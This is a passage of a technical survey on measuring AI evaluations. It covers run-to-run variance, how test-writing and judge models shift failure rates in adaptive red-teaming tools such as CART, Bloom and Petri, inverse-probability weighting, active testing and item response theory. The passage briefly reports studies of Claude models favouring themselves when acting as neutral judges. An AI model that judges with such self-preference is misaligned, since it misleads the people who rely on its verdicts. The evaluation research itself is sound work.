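*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a rerun of a fixed test. In each of two sessions, a small coding agent attempted the same 128 tasks four times. It succeeded on 103 of 512 attempts in the first session and 97 in the second. On 93 of the tasks, all eight attempts had the same outcome, so only the other 35 contributed any variation. The estimated standard deviation between sessions was 1.0 point, compared with 1.75 from the ordinary formula. As with the SWE-bench reruns, the formula overstates the variation because the tasks stay the same. An adaptive rerun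 does not have this advantage, because its items change as well as its outcomes.

Small adaptive evaluations can vary a lot between runs. *AMT-X* (2026) reports three runs of a multi-turn safety test with identical settings, each covering six target models and seven risk categories, for 42 tests per run. The full failure rates were 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% (28, 29 and 33 full failures). Their standard deviation is about 6 points, close to the 7 points that the binomial formula gives for 42 tests, so chance alone could explain the spread. The breakdown by model and category comes from the third run, which had the highest failure rate. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether the same rankings held in the other two runs.

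Bloom writes new scenarios every time it runs, but it does not adapt each scenario to the results of earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour, and the standard deviations between sets were mostly small.

Averages over repeated runs can also appear to settle because of arithmetic. *When No Benchmark Exists* concludes that scores stabilise to within about a point by ten runs. Its evidence, reported earlier, is that the typical distance from a ten-run reference falls from 8.3 to 0.9 points. But a nine-run average leaves out only one of the ten runs. If that run is d points above the ten-run average, the average of the other nine is d/9 points below it. The typical distance after nine runs must therefore be a ninth of the distance after one run, and 8.3/9 is about 0.9. The same ratio appears when the study applies this check to Petri,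 an open-source auditing tool in which one model probes another, where the distance falls from 0.38 to 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 10.

An evaluator needs to know how close a ten-run average comes to the average of a very large number of runs. If single runs follow a bell curve, the typical distance would be about 2.8 points, three times the reported figure. The study calculated these distances for single scenarios, and an average over many scenarios should vary less.

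In the study's main example, two sizes of a Norwegian model, Borealis, averaged 42.3% and 43.7% over ten complete runs each of a 36-scenario test, with standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, so even ten runs of each model are not enough to tell them apart. With one run of each, the difference would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant.

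### How the test generator moves the plateau

Even if repeated runs agree, the value they settle on depends on which models write and judge the tests. Zhang and colleagues had each of seven models write tests and each of the same seven judge them, giving 49 combinations. The target was always Kimi K2.6, and all runs drew on the same collection of starting cases. The measured failure rate, which is the discovery rate of each particular search, ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%.

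Averaged over the seven judges, the failure rate was 12.7% when Gemini wrote the tests and 57.8% when GPT-5.5 did. Averaged over the seven generators, it ranged only from 17.3% with Claude as judge to 28.5% with GPT-5.5 as judge. Zhang and colleagues calculate that differences between generators account for 73.9% of the variation in the 49 results and differences between judges for 5.6%, leaving 20.5% unexplained.

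Much of the generator's share comes from GPT-5.5, which was unusually productive. The averages for the other six generators all lie between 12.7% and 25.8%. Without the seven runs in which GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the generator still accounts for the largest share of the variation in the published results, at about 40%, compared with 22% for the judge and 38% for the remainder.

Some of the remaining 20.5% may come from how particular generators and judges interact, and some from variation between repeated runs of the same pair. With about 285 tests per pair, ordinary sampling error would explain only about 1.5 of the 20.5 percentage points. Steering could add much more variation between runs, however. A standard deviation of about 9 points between repeated runs of the same pair would produce the whole remainder without any interaction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one run per pair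 cannot separate the two sources. Even three repeats of a few pairs would help to separate them.

CART compared target models using a single pair, with Claude writing the tests and Gemini judging. On Kimi, the failure rate with this pair was 9.7%, among the lowest of the 49 pairs, but it was 77.0% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests with the same judge. Using one pair for every target makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might differ with another pair.

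The tester's set-up can also change how models compare. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models on their tendency to favour themselves when acting as neutral judges. They varied the set-up and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every set-up, while the other three changed places. In another experiment, they kept the scenarios the same and changed the model that conducted the conversations. When GPT-5 conducted them, a model instructed to become increasingly cheerful scored only about 1 point above its normal version on a ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points when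 other models did.

A stronger tester can also make a comparison worse. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, the strongest auditor, GPT-5, pushed the scores of all the safe models down into a narrow band, so the differences between them largely disappeared. With weaker auditors, the target accounted for more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge. Its partial η², which measures how much of the variation goes with one factor after allowing for the others, was 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. When the researchers added GPT-5 as both auditor and judge, the figures became about 0.46 for the target, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 for the judge. For comparing models, the study recommends an auditor whose ability suits the targets. An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures has less reason to avoid a strong auditor. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a guide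 for users of Petri, advises using a strong reasoning model as auditor and describes a weak one as the most common cause of disappointing audits.

*ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a procedure for auditing generative AI, distinguishes three reasons why a score might change: a different estimand, a different estimate of the same estimand, or ordinary variation between runs. A new test generator usually changes the estimand because it replaces the population of tests. More runs with the new generator would not bring the score back towards the old one.

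### What the judge adds

In an adaptive run, a judge affects the score both by marking each response and through the influence of its marks on the choice of the next test. CART's matrix combines the two effects. With GPT-5.5 as generator, Gemini's verdicts gave the highest failure rate of the seven judges and Claude's the lowest. With Claude as generator, Gemini's verdicts gave the lowest rate of all, 9.7%, and Claude's gave 20.3%. Strictness or leniency alone would not move a judge from one end of the range to the other.

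Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of marking by giving all seven judges the same stored prompts and the same answers from Kimi. The judges reported failure rates from 0% to 5.5%, a far smaller gap than the 49 points between them on GPT-5.5's adaptive tests. But nearly all of the stored answers were easy passes, so the judges had little to disagree about.

A second check used 282 cases from a run in which Kimi wrote the tests, answered them and judged the answers. Six other models re-marked every case, giving 1,692 reviews, and agreed with the original pass or fail in 98.9% of them. About 17.5% of the tests in that run had failed, so a reviewer who passed everything would have agreed about 82.5% of the time. The reviewers accepted the whole judgement, including the reasoning and evidence, in 97.5% of all reviews, but in 89.7% of those about whether the target expressed appropriate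 uncertainty.

The second check suggests that marking was consistent in that run, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share blind spots. The reviewers also saw the original judgement after making their own assessment, which could have influenced them. More importantly, the check does not cover the runs in which GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, where the judges' failure rates differed most. To explain that gap, all seven judges would have to mark the transcripts from all seven of those runs. If their marks agreed, the gap must have come mainly from the paths the searches took.

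Judges do not always agree so well. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined individual safety ratings on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. General differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' differing reactions to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. These figures are compatible with CART's 5.6%, because they describe single ratings of the same responses, while CART's figure describes failure rates from whole runs with different tests. The share of variance due to judges also depends on what else varies, and CART's generators differed so much that even large differences between judges would be a modest part of the total.

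A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same replies. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, which describes the development of a Tamil language model, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) had Kimi K3 decide, at temperature zero, whether each of 100 stored replies was usable. In four passes over the same replies, it judged 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable.

Between the first two passes, 13 verdicts changed, all on borderline replies. The total fell by 11, so 12 of them must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. Random changes on borderline replies would rarely be so one-sided, so the judge probably became stricter overall between the two passes. Such a shift affects many replies at once, which the ordinary standard error does not account for. The four totals have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, almost as large as the 5-point sampling error for 100 replies.

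Kumaresan and colleagues responded by averaging several passes and treating differences of a few points as unresolved. This works for stored replies, but in an adaptive run, a borderline verdict also influences which test comes next. Marking the finished transcripts again does not capture that variation, so an evaluator has to repeat the whole run.

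## What does a failure rate found by adaptive search measure?

The discovery rate of an adaptive search is the share of its tests that the model fails. This rate can be several times higher than the failure rate users would encounter, even if repeated runs agree on it. An evaluator can estimate the users' rate from the discovery rate if she knows how likely the search was to pick each test and how common such requests are in use. She usually knows neither when a model writes the tests during the run.

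### Four failure rates for one chatbot

Suppose the chatbot handles only two topics, and invents a source on 5% of history prompts and 50% of medical prompts. An evaluator who tests both topics equally gets a failure rate of 27.5%. A search that puts 80% of its tests on medicine gets 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%. If 95% of users' requests concern history and 5% concern medicine, the chatbot fails on 7.25% of their requests.

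| Quantity | In the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 41% | Whether to continue the search, and what to fix |
| Benchmark average | 27.5% | Which system does better on the same tests |
| Prevalence | 7.25% | How many failures to plan for after release |
| Worst case | At least 50% | Whether to restrict or block a use |

The worst case is the failure rate on the worst prompts anyone could send. The medical average is a lower bound for it, because the model may fail every time on some medical prompts. More searching can raise this bound but cannot rule out worse prompts.

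These quantities can change by very different amounts. If the developer halves the medical failure rate and keeps the same split of tests, the discovery rate falls from 41% to 21%, but prevalence falls only from 7.25% to 6%. If she instead cuts the history failure rate from 5% to 2%, the discovery rate falls only to 40.4%, while prevalence falls to 4.4%.

Discovery rates can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rival chatbot fails on 20% of prompts in both topics. Neither topic is weaker than the other, so the rival's discovery rate is also 20%. That is about half the first chatbot's 41%, yet in use the rival would fail nearly three times as often as the first chatbot.

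An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which depends on the mix of goals tested, the criteria for success, the test conditions and how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if their estimands are comparable and both tests measure them accurately.

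### Adaptive testing as search and as measurement

People who use adaptive testing to find failures will judge it by what it finds. The search above finds an average of 41 failures in 100 tests, while 100 randomly chosen user requests would yield about seven. Developers can learn from each failure however the search reached it. Random sampling is also poor at finding rare problems. If a failure affects one request in 1,000, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time.

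Zhang and colleagues present CART as this kind of search, and warn that its rates do not estimate prevalence. They want each run to record what it tested and why, so that reviewers can check the findings. CART also has to vary features such as domain, language and format across prompts, because developers would learn less from 41 rewordings of one failure than from ten distinct failures.

Someone who uses adaptive testing to estimate a failure rate will judge the estimate by its bias (how far it is from the true rate on average) and its error (how much it varies around that average). As an estimate of prevalence, 41% is nearly 34 points too high, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce that bias. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the system may be safe or the search may be weak, as with some of CART's test writers.

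Both standards are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. An evaluator with enough budget can search for failures and use a separate random sample to estimate their prevalence. To use one set of tests for both purposes, she has to record each test's selection probability during the search and use these probabilities to weight the results.

### Inverse-probability weighting

History makes up 95% of use but only 20% of the steered tests, so each history test should count as 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 tests. Each medical test should count as 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. In 100 tests, the search finds on average one failure among the 20 history tests and 40 among the 80 medical tests. The weighted total is 4.75 + 2.5 = 7.25 failures per 100 tests, which matches the prevalence.

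The weighted estimate is right on average, but it is imprecise. If the evaluator fixes the 20–80 split in advance, its standard error is

√(0.95² × 0.05 × 0.95/20 + 0.05² × 0.5 × 0.5/80) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. With 95 history tests and five medical tests, it would be 2.4 points. The 100 steered tests are therefore worth only about 27 proportional ones. Nearly all the error comes from the 20 history tests, where one extra failure raises the estimate by 4.75 points. An extra medical failure raises it by only 0.06 points.

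Even the best split, about 89 history tests and 11 medical ones, would only lower the standard error to 2.3 points. Steering helps more when the common topic is very safe. If history prompts failed only 0.1% of the time, the 20–80 split would give a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 for proportional sampling. But the evaluator would need to know beforehand that history prompts failed that rarely, and 20 history tests without a failure are too few to establish it.

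The same method works for individual items. Suppose the search draws from a bank of N items and picks item i with probability qᵢ. The evaluator scores a failure as 1/(Nqᵢ) and a pass as zero. If item i fails, it adds qᵢ × 1/(Nqᵢ) = 1/N to the expected score, whatever the value of qᵢ. The expected score is therefore the bank's true failure rate. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) applies a version called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to search-engine evaluation. Its sampling probabilities change from round to round, so it calculates each document's overall chance of selection at the end and weights by its inverse.

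Every item must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the search could never pick a history prompt, the weighted estimate would average 2.5%, because the 4.75 points that history contributes would be missing. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the bias always equals the contribution of the excluded items. A program that always picks the most promising item has this problem. An easy fix is to pick at random with higher probabilities for promising items, or to pick uniformly from the whole bank a fixed share of the time.

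A non-zero probability of being drawn removes the bias, but the estimate can still have a very large error. If the search rarely draws a kind of failure that is common in real use, most runs will miss it, and the few that find it will give it an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the search finds many failures.

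*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated 35 failure rates by sampling answers from altered models and reweighting them, as Angell and colleagues did. It used 1,024 rollouts per case at each setting. With the alteration three units from its reference setting, the median estimate was off by a factor of only 1.33, but one was too low by a factor of 283. A single answer had supplied 99.1% of the estimate of the same rate at a neighbouring setting. That answer did not appear in the new sample, and nothing in the failures that the search did find showed that anything was missing.

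### Tests that a model writes during the run

CART picks its risk categories by a random rule, so an evaluator could calculate or simulate how likely each category was to be picked at each step. But a model writes the prompts within each category after seeing earlier results. To weight one of these prompts, the evaluator would need to know how likely the model was to write it and how often users would send it. The probability of writing it is rarely available for commercial models. How often users would send that exact wording is usually impossible to estimate, because they may never have sent it.

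Weighting by topic still overestimates the prevalence of failures if the search generates harder prompts than users write. Suppose its history prompts fail 20% of the time and its medical prompts fail 80% of the time. With the correct topic weights of 95% for history and 5% for medical, the estimate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%, about three times the true prevalence.

The problem disappears if the tests come from a known distribution. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a set of parameters defines each test, and each combination of parameters has a known probability. The program repeatedly shifts its sampling towards combinations that produce errors, then corrects for the shift by weighting the results (importance sampling). It also draws some tests from the original distribution, which limits the weights. If a tenth of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed ten.

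An evaluator without such a distribution can have a model write a large bank of prompts before testing begins, then select from it with recorded probabilities. The weighted failure rate is a valid estimate for that bank, but it estimates prevalence only if the bank resembles real use.

### Bias in the average for each topic

The calculations above assumed a fixed split of tests between topics. In a real search, the split depends on the results. This biases each topic's own average downwards because, as explained earlier, further tests correct high early readings more often than low ones.

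*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* gives exact formulas for a search with three tests. The evaluator tests each topic once, then gives the third test to the topic with the higher observed failure rate. Ties go to history, the first topic. Medicine gets the third test only if its first test failed and the history test passed, which happens 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time. In those cases, the third test lowers medicine's observed failure rate from 100% to 75% on average. Across all searches, medicine's observed rate is therefore on average 0.475 × 25, or 11.9 points, below the true 50%, and history's is 1.2 points too low. Weighting these two averages by the topics' shares of use gives an overall failure rate of 5.5%, while the true rate is 7.25%.

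Shin and colleagues derive a general formula for the bias of a topic's average:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tests)/expected number of tests

If runs with a high average also tend to give the topic more tests, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Thompson sampling, the rule CART uses, behaves this way when the total number of tests is fixed. The formula also implies that the size of the bias cannot exceed the standard deviation of the average multiplied by the relative variation in the number of tests. For example, if a topic's average varies between runs by 5 points and its number of tests by 30%, the bias is at most 1.5 points in either direction.

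The bias may last longest in the safer topics, which may account for most real use. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* includes simulations of lil' UCB, an algorithm that favours options with high averages or few tests. The bias soon vanished for the option with the highest average but could persist for the others, which in a search for failures are the safer topics.

The evaluator can avoid this bias by weighting each result by the probability of selecting its topic at the moment of the draw, instead of weighting the final averages. This requires some randomness at every step. In the three-test search, one topic always has no chance of receiving the third test, so the evaluator cannot weight its result correctly.

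Reporting only the worst topic adds an upward bias. If a model fails 10% of the time on each of ten topics and the evaluator tests each topic 20 times, the highest observed failure rate will average about 21%. Shin and colleagues prove that when lil' UCB also decides when to stop and which option to report, the reported average is too high in expectation, even though the algorithm's sampling rule alone would make it too low. An evaluator publishing a failure rate for the worst topic should therefore measure that rate again with new prompts.

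### Corrections from active testing

Active testing applies these ideas to a fixed bank of items whose answers are expensive to check. A program chooses which items to check and normally uses each one only once. Simple inverse-probability weights no longer work, because an item that has already been used cannot come up again. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by combining the known results of the used items with a weighted estimate for the rest. They then adjust the weights so that early tests do not count more than later ones on average. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which multiplies each result by

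weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here N is the size of the bank, M is the total number of tests, m is the position of this test in the sequence, and q is the probability with which the program picked the item at that point. If the program picks uniformly, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Every weight is also 1 if the program tests the whole bank. For a bank of 10,000 prompts in the deployment mix and a budget of 100 tests, the first test in the 20–80 search has a weight of 4.71 if it is on history and 0.07 if it is on medicine. These are close to the earlier values of 4.75 and 0.0625 because 100 tests use only 1% of the bank.

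These weights correct for selection only. Farquhar and colleagues treat the bias from fitting a system to the same data as a separate problem.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used LURE to evaluate image classifiers. A plain average over the items a classifier is least sure about overestimates its error, because these items are harder than usual. With LURE and a good surrogate (a second model that predicts where the first will go wrong), active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object.

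The number of samples saved depends on the surrogate. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, choosing items by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than random sampling. A classifier can be wrong with high confidence, so the program rarely picks some of the errors with the highest loss, and gives them very large weights when it does.

In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that random sampling beat LURE on CIFAR-100 and another image set, in 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels. They used a different classifier and surrogate from Kossen and colleagues, and think their surrogate predicted the errors poorly. To reduce this problem, they use another model's predictions to estimate the error on every item, and apply the weights to the differences between the estimated and actual errors. This version matched or beat random sampling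 on all six of their datasets once it had enough labels, and its confidence intervals reached their target coverage.

### Factorized Active Querying

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) applies a similar combination of predictions and weights to language-model benchmarks. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, uses the results of earlier models on the same questions. It describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers. It uses these numbers to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, and updates the new model's numbers after every answer. Item response theory, covered in the next section, works in a related way.

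Each test produces an estimate of accuracy on the whole bank:

estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction)/(Nq)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the prediction is for the tested question, and q is the probability of picking that question. The final score is the average of these estimates. The same formula works for failures. Suppose the program predicts failure rates of 4% for history and 60% for medicine, which average 6.8% over the deployment mix, while the true rates are 5% and 50%. The weighted corrections average 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true 7.25%. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and less variable, but bad predictions do not bias the estimate as long as the predictions and selection probabilities use only earlier results.

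If the true probabilities p were known, the best rule would be to pick each question with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)). In the chatbot example, this rule makes a medical prompt about 2.3 times as likely to be picked as a history prompt and puts 11% of tests on medicine, compared with the search's 80%. Wu and colleagues use predicted probabilities instead, and early in the run they also favour questions expected to give the program the most information about the new model. By default, they reserve 5% of the selection probability for uniform sampling, so no question's chance of being picked falls below a twentieth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

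The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the full bank is valid for large samples even if the prediction model is wrong, but the guarantee is not exact for small samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple bound valid at any sample size would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate after 1,200 tests, which is useless for a rate between 0% and 100%. They note that sharper bounds may be possible.

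They tested the method on results from about 4,400 models and 21,600 questions, using the older half of the models as history and repeating each evaluation of a newer model 100 times. With complete historical data, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave as narrow an interval as 7,515 random ones. The best alternative at each budget would have needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions to match the method. The intervals' coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets.

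The savings depend heavily on the historical data. They were modest when only 0.1% of the past results were available. When a benchmark had no results of its own, the method transferred information from another benchmark, and its questions were worth at most 1.32 times as many random ones. Tuning the method can also require extra tests on other models, and the reported savings do not account for these tests. At larger budgets, an older method that goes through the questions in a fixed order sometimes did as well or better with the same predictions.

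Factorized Active Querying can pick the same question twice, which wastes part of the budget. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that never repeats an item and is unbiased at every sample size. On eight datasets, this version was more efficient than the fixed-order method in most settings, but its results against simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, were mixed.

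Both methods estimate a benchmark average, which equals prevalence only if the bank matches real use. The later version can also give an interval for the wider population from which the bank is a random sample. If the evaluator used 10,000 randomly chosen user requests as her bank, the random selection would add a standard error of only about 0.26 percentage points at a failure rate of 7.25%. She would probably not save many tests compared with random sampling unless she had earlier models' results on those requests or some other good way to predict failures.

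## How much testing does adaptive item selection save?

An adaptive test can often rank models almost as well as a full benchmark while using only a few per cent of its items. A small random sample gives much of the same saving. The adaptive tests described below sometimes needed a tenth as many items as a random sample, and sometimes needed more than the random sample did. They work best when results from many earlier models are available for the same benchmark and the aim is to rank models rather than estimate a failure rate.

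The share of a benchmark that an adaptive method skips can be a misleading measure of the testing it saves, because the error of a random sample hardly depends on the benchmark's size. If a chatbot fails on 20% of items, testing it on 100 random items gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points whether the benchmark has 2,000 items or 20,000, even though the sample skips 95% of the smaller benchmark and 99.5% of the larger. An evaluator has to compare adaptive selection with random selection to see what the adaptive method adds.

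### Item response theory

Most of these tests rely on item response theory (IRT), which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions. It places test-takers and items on one scale. Each model has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. In the one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, the probability that the model passes the item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

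A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. For the chatbot, a pass is an answer with no invented sources, so θ measures how reliably it avoids inventing them.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

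With a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit below the item's difficulty passes 12% of the time, and a model one unit above it passes 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, those rates are 38% and 62%, so a single result gives little information about the model's ability.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes two phases. In calibration, evaluators collect results from many test-takers and estimate the parameters of every item. In scoring, they hold those parameters fixed and estimate a new model's ability from a small number of items.

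To choose the items, the program calculates their Fisher information, which measures how much a result should sharpen the estimate of θ. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

information = a²P(1 − P)

Information is highest, at a²/4, when the model has an even chance of passing. At a 99% chance it is only about a twenty-fifth of that. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of θ follows from the total:

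standard error = 1/√(sum of information)

The program gives the model the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate and repeats. Exam designers call this computerized adaptive testing.

For the update, the program needs a starting assumption, usually that θ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable value of θ after a set of results is then the one that satisfies

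θ = sum of a(u − P)

Here u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the pass probability at the new θ. Unexpected results move the estimate most. For example, if the model had an 80% chance of passing an item, a pass adds 0.2a to the sum and a failure subtracts 0.8a. Since P depends on θ, the program finds the solution by trial and error.

### A five-item test by hand

Suppose the evaluator has a calibrated bank of ten prompts. Nine have a discrimination of 2 and difficulties from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The tenth has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. She starts with an estimate of θ = 0.

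| Step | Difficulty of prompt | Information when chosen | Result | New θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Pass | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | Fail | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.52 | Fail | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Pass | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The first prompt gives 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information. The chatbot passes, and the new estimate is θ = 0.52, which satisfies θ = 2(1 − P) with P at 74%. At step 4, the tenth prompt is the closest match to the estimate of 0.64, but its low discrimination limits it to 0.25 units. The prompt with difficulty 1.5 is much too hard for the chatbot but gives twice as much information, so the program picks it.

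The five chosen prompts give a total of 3.40 units of information at the final estimate, so the standard error is 1/√3.40 = 0.54. Five random prompts from this bank would give about 2.05 units on average, for a standard error of about 0.70. It would take about eight random prompts to match the five chosen ones.

The chatbot passed three of five prompts, but a better chatbot would get harder prompts and might also pass three, so the evaluator has to use the curves to convert θ into a failure rate instead of relying on the raw pass count. On a large set of prompts with the same mix of curves as this bank, θ = 0.61 corresponds to a predicted failure rate of 38%. The 95% interval for θ runs from about −0.45 to 1.68, which corresponds to failure rates from 61% down to 17%, so five prompts are far too few. Reducing the standard error of θ to 0.3 requires 11.1 units of information, or at least 12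 perfectly matched prompts with a discrimination of 2 or 45 with a discrimination of 1.

### Adaptive tests compared with random selection

Four recent studies used this approach with different calibration data. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models, then tested saved checkpoints from the training of six others. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which uses results from more than 3,000 models and adds a third parameter for the chance that a weak model gets an item right anyway.

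*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended the one-parameter curve to continuous scores, such as translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve gives the expected score P, and the variance is proportional to P(1 − P). *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on a non-public medical exam with 2,815 questions, using item parameters from more than 40,000 medical students.

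| Test | Calibration data | Items per model | Measure | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking | 102 models | 50 | Distance from true rank (lower is better) | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| ATLAS, on HellaSwag | Over 3,000 models | 41 (random: 100) | Average error in θ | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| Continuous scores | 17 models at four temperatures | About 22 | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
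| Medical exam | Over 40,000 students | 37 on average | Root-mean-square error in θ | 0.150 | 0.174 |

Some of the improvement comes from scoring rather than item selection. Hofmann and colleagues used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests the same skill. With 100 random items scored by accuracy, the predictions were off by 16.9 places on average. Scoring random items by θ reduced the error to 10.6 places, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.7, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from the scoring. Fifty adaptive items did slightly better than 500 random items scored by accuracy (8.8 places against 9.1), but 500 random items scored by θ did better than both, at 8.4.

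Adaptive selection did more to steady the scores. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much the score jumped between successive checkpoints, relative to the overall change during training. With 100 items, the ratio was 19.8 for ordinary accuracy, 17.8 for random items scored by θ and 6.1 for adaptive selection. Their program also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, a set of 100 adaptive items contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

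The benefit also depends on which score an evaluator wants. When Li and colleagues converted θ back into the percentage of correct answers, the three ATLAS settings and the 100 random items had similar errors. With its loosest stopping setting, ATLAS used 30 to 32 items, about a third as many, and was off by 2.1 points on HellaSwag, 2.3 on TruthfulQA and 5.0 on WinoGrande. The random items were off by 2.4, 2.1 and 4.9 points.

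However, the estimates from those random items also relied on the fitted curves. A plain average of 100 random results is off by at most about 4 points on average, whatever the pass rate. On WinoGrande, every method in the comparison was off by 4.8 points or more, so the curves probably added error there.

The 99% accuracy that Balkır and colleagues report covers only the pairs of models their program ranked with confidence. The program labelled 51% of pairs as tied, compared with only 26% in a full evaluation. If every pair must be ordered, the program's rank correlation of 0.75 means about 88% are in the right order, compared with 81% for random selection with the same amount of testing. Using a fixed set of the most discriminating items put about 86% in the right order, so adapting the items to each model added little on average.

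The medical study shows the saving most directly with simulated test-takers, for whom the adaptive test needed an average of 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, compared with 89 for random selection. For the 38 real models, the adaptive test used an average of 37 questions, 1.3% of the bank, and its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The table's error comparison understates the benefit, because Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 random tests per model but ran the adaptive test once.

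Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full exam. Neighbouring models were only 0.08 units apart on average and the typical error was 0.15, so some neighbours should have changed places. A repeat of the study would probably not produce a perfect match.

Models of middling ability needed as few as 23 questions, while OpenAI's o1 needed 73. Its ability was about 2.3, but the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so there were none that o1 had an even chance of failing. Hofmann and colleagues needed about 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through it to reach the same precision. When the number needed varies this much, ending the test at a chosen standard error saves items. The next section covers whether this stopping rule is valid.

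### Where the savings disappear

Calibration takes a lot of computation unless someone else has already done it. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperatures on every item, which is equivalent to 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive evaluation saves about 98% of a full one, so it takes about 70 of them to make up for the calibration. A public leaderboard or a laboratory that tests every checkpoint can reach that number quickly, but a developer with 500 newly written prompts and two versions of a chatbot cannot.

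The curves are also fitted to a particular set of models, and different items may be hard for new ones. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping setting, this split by date gave an average error of 0.126 in θ and 4.4 points in accuracy, compared with 0.084 and 3.2 points for a random split. When they instead held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, the error in θ was 0.091.

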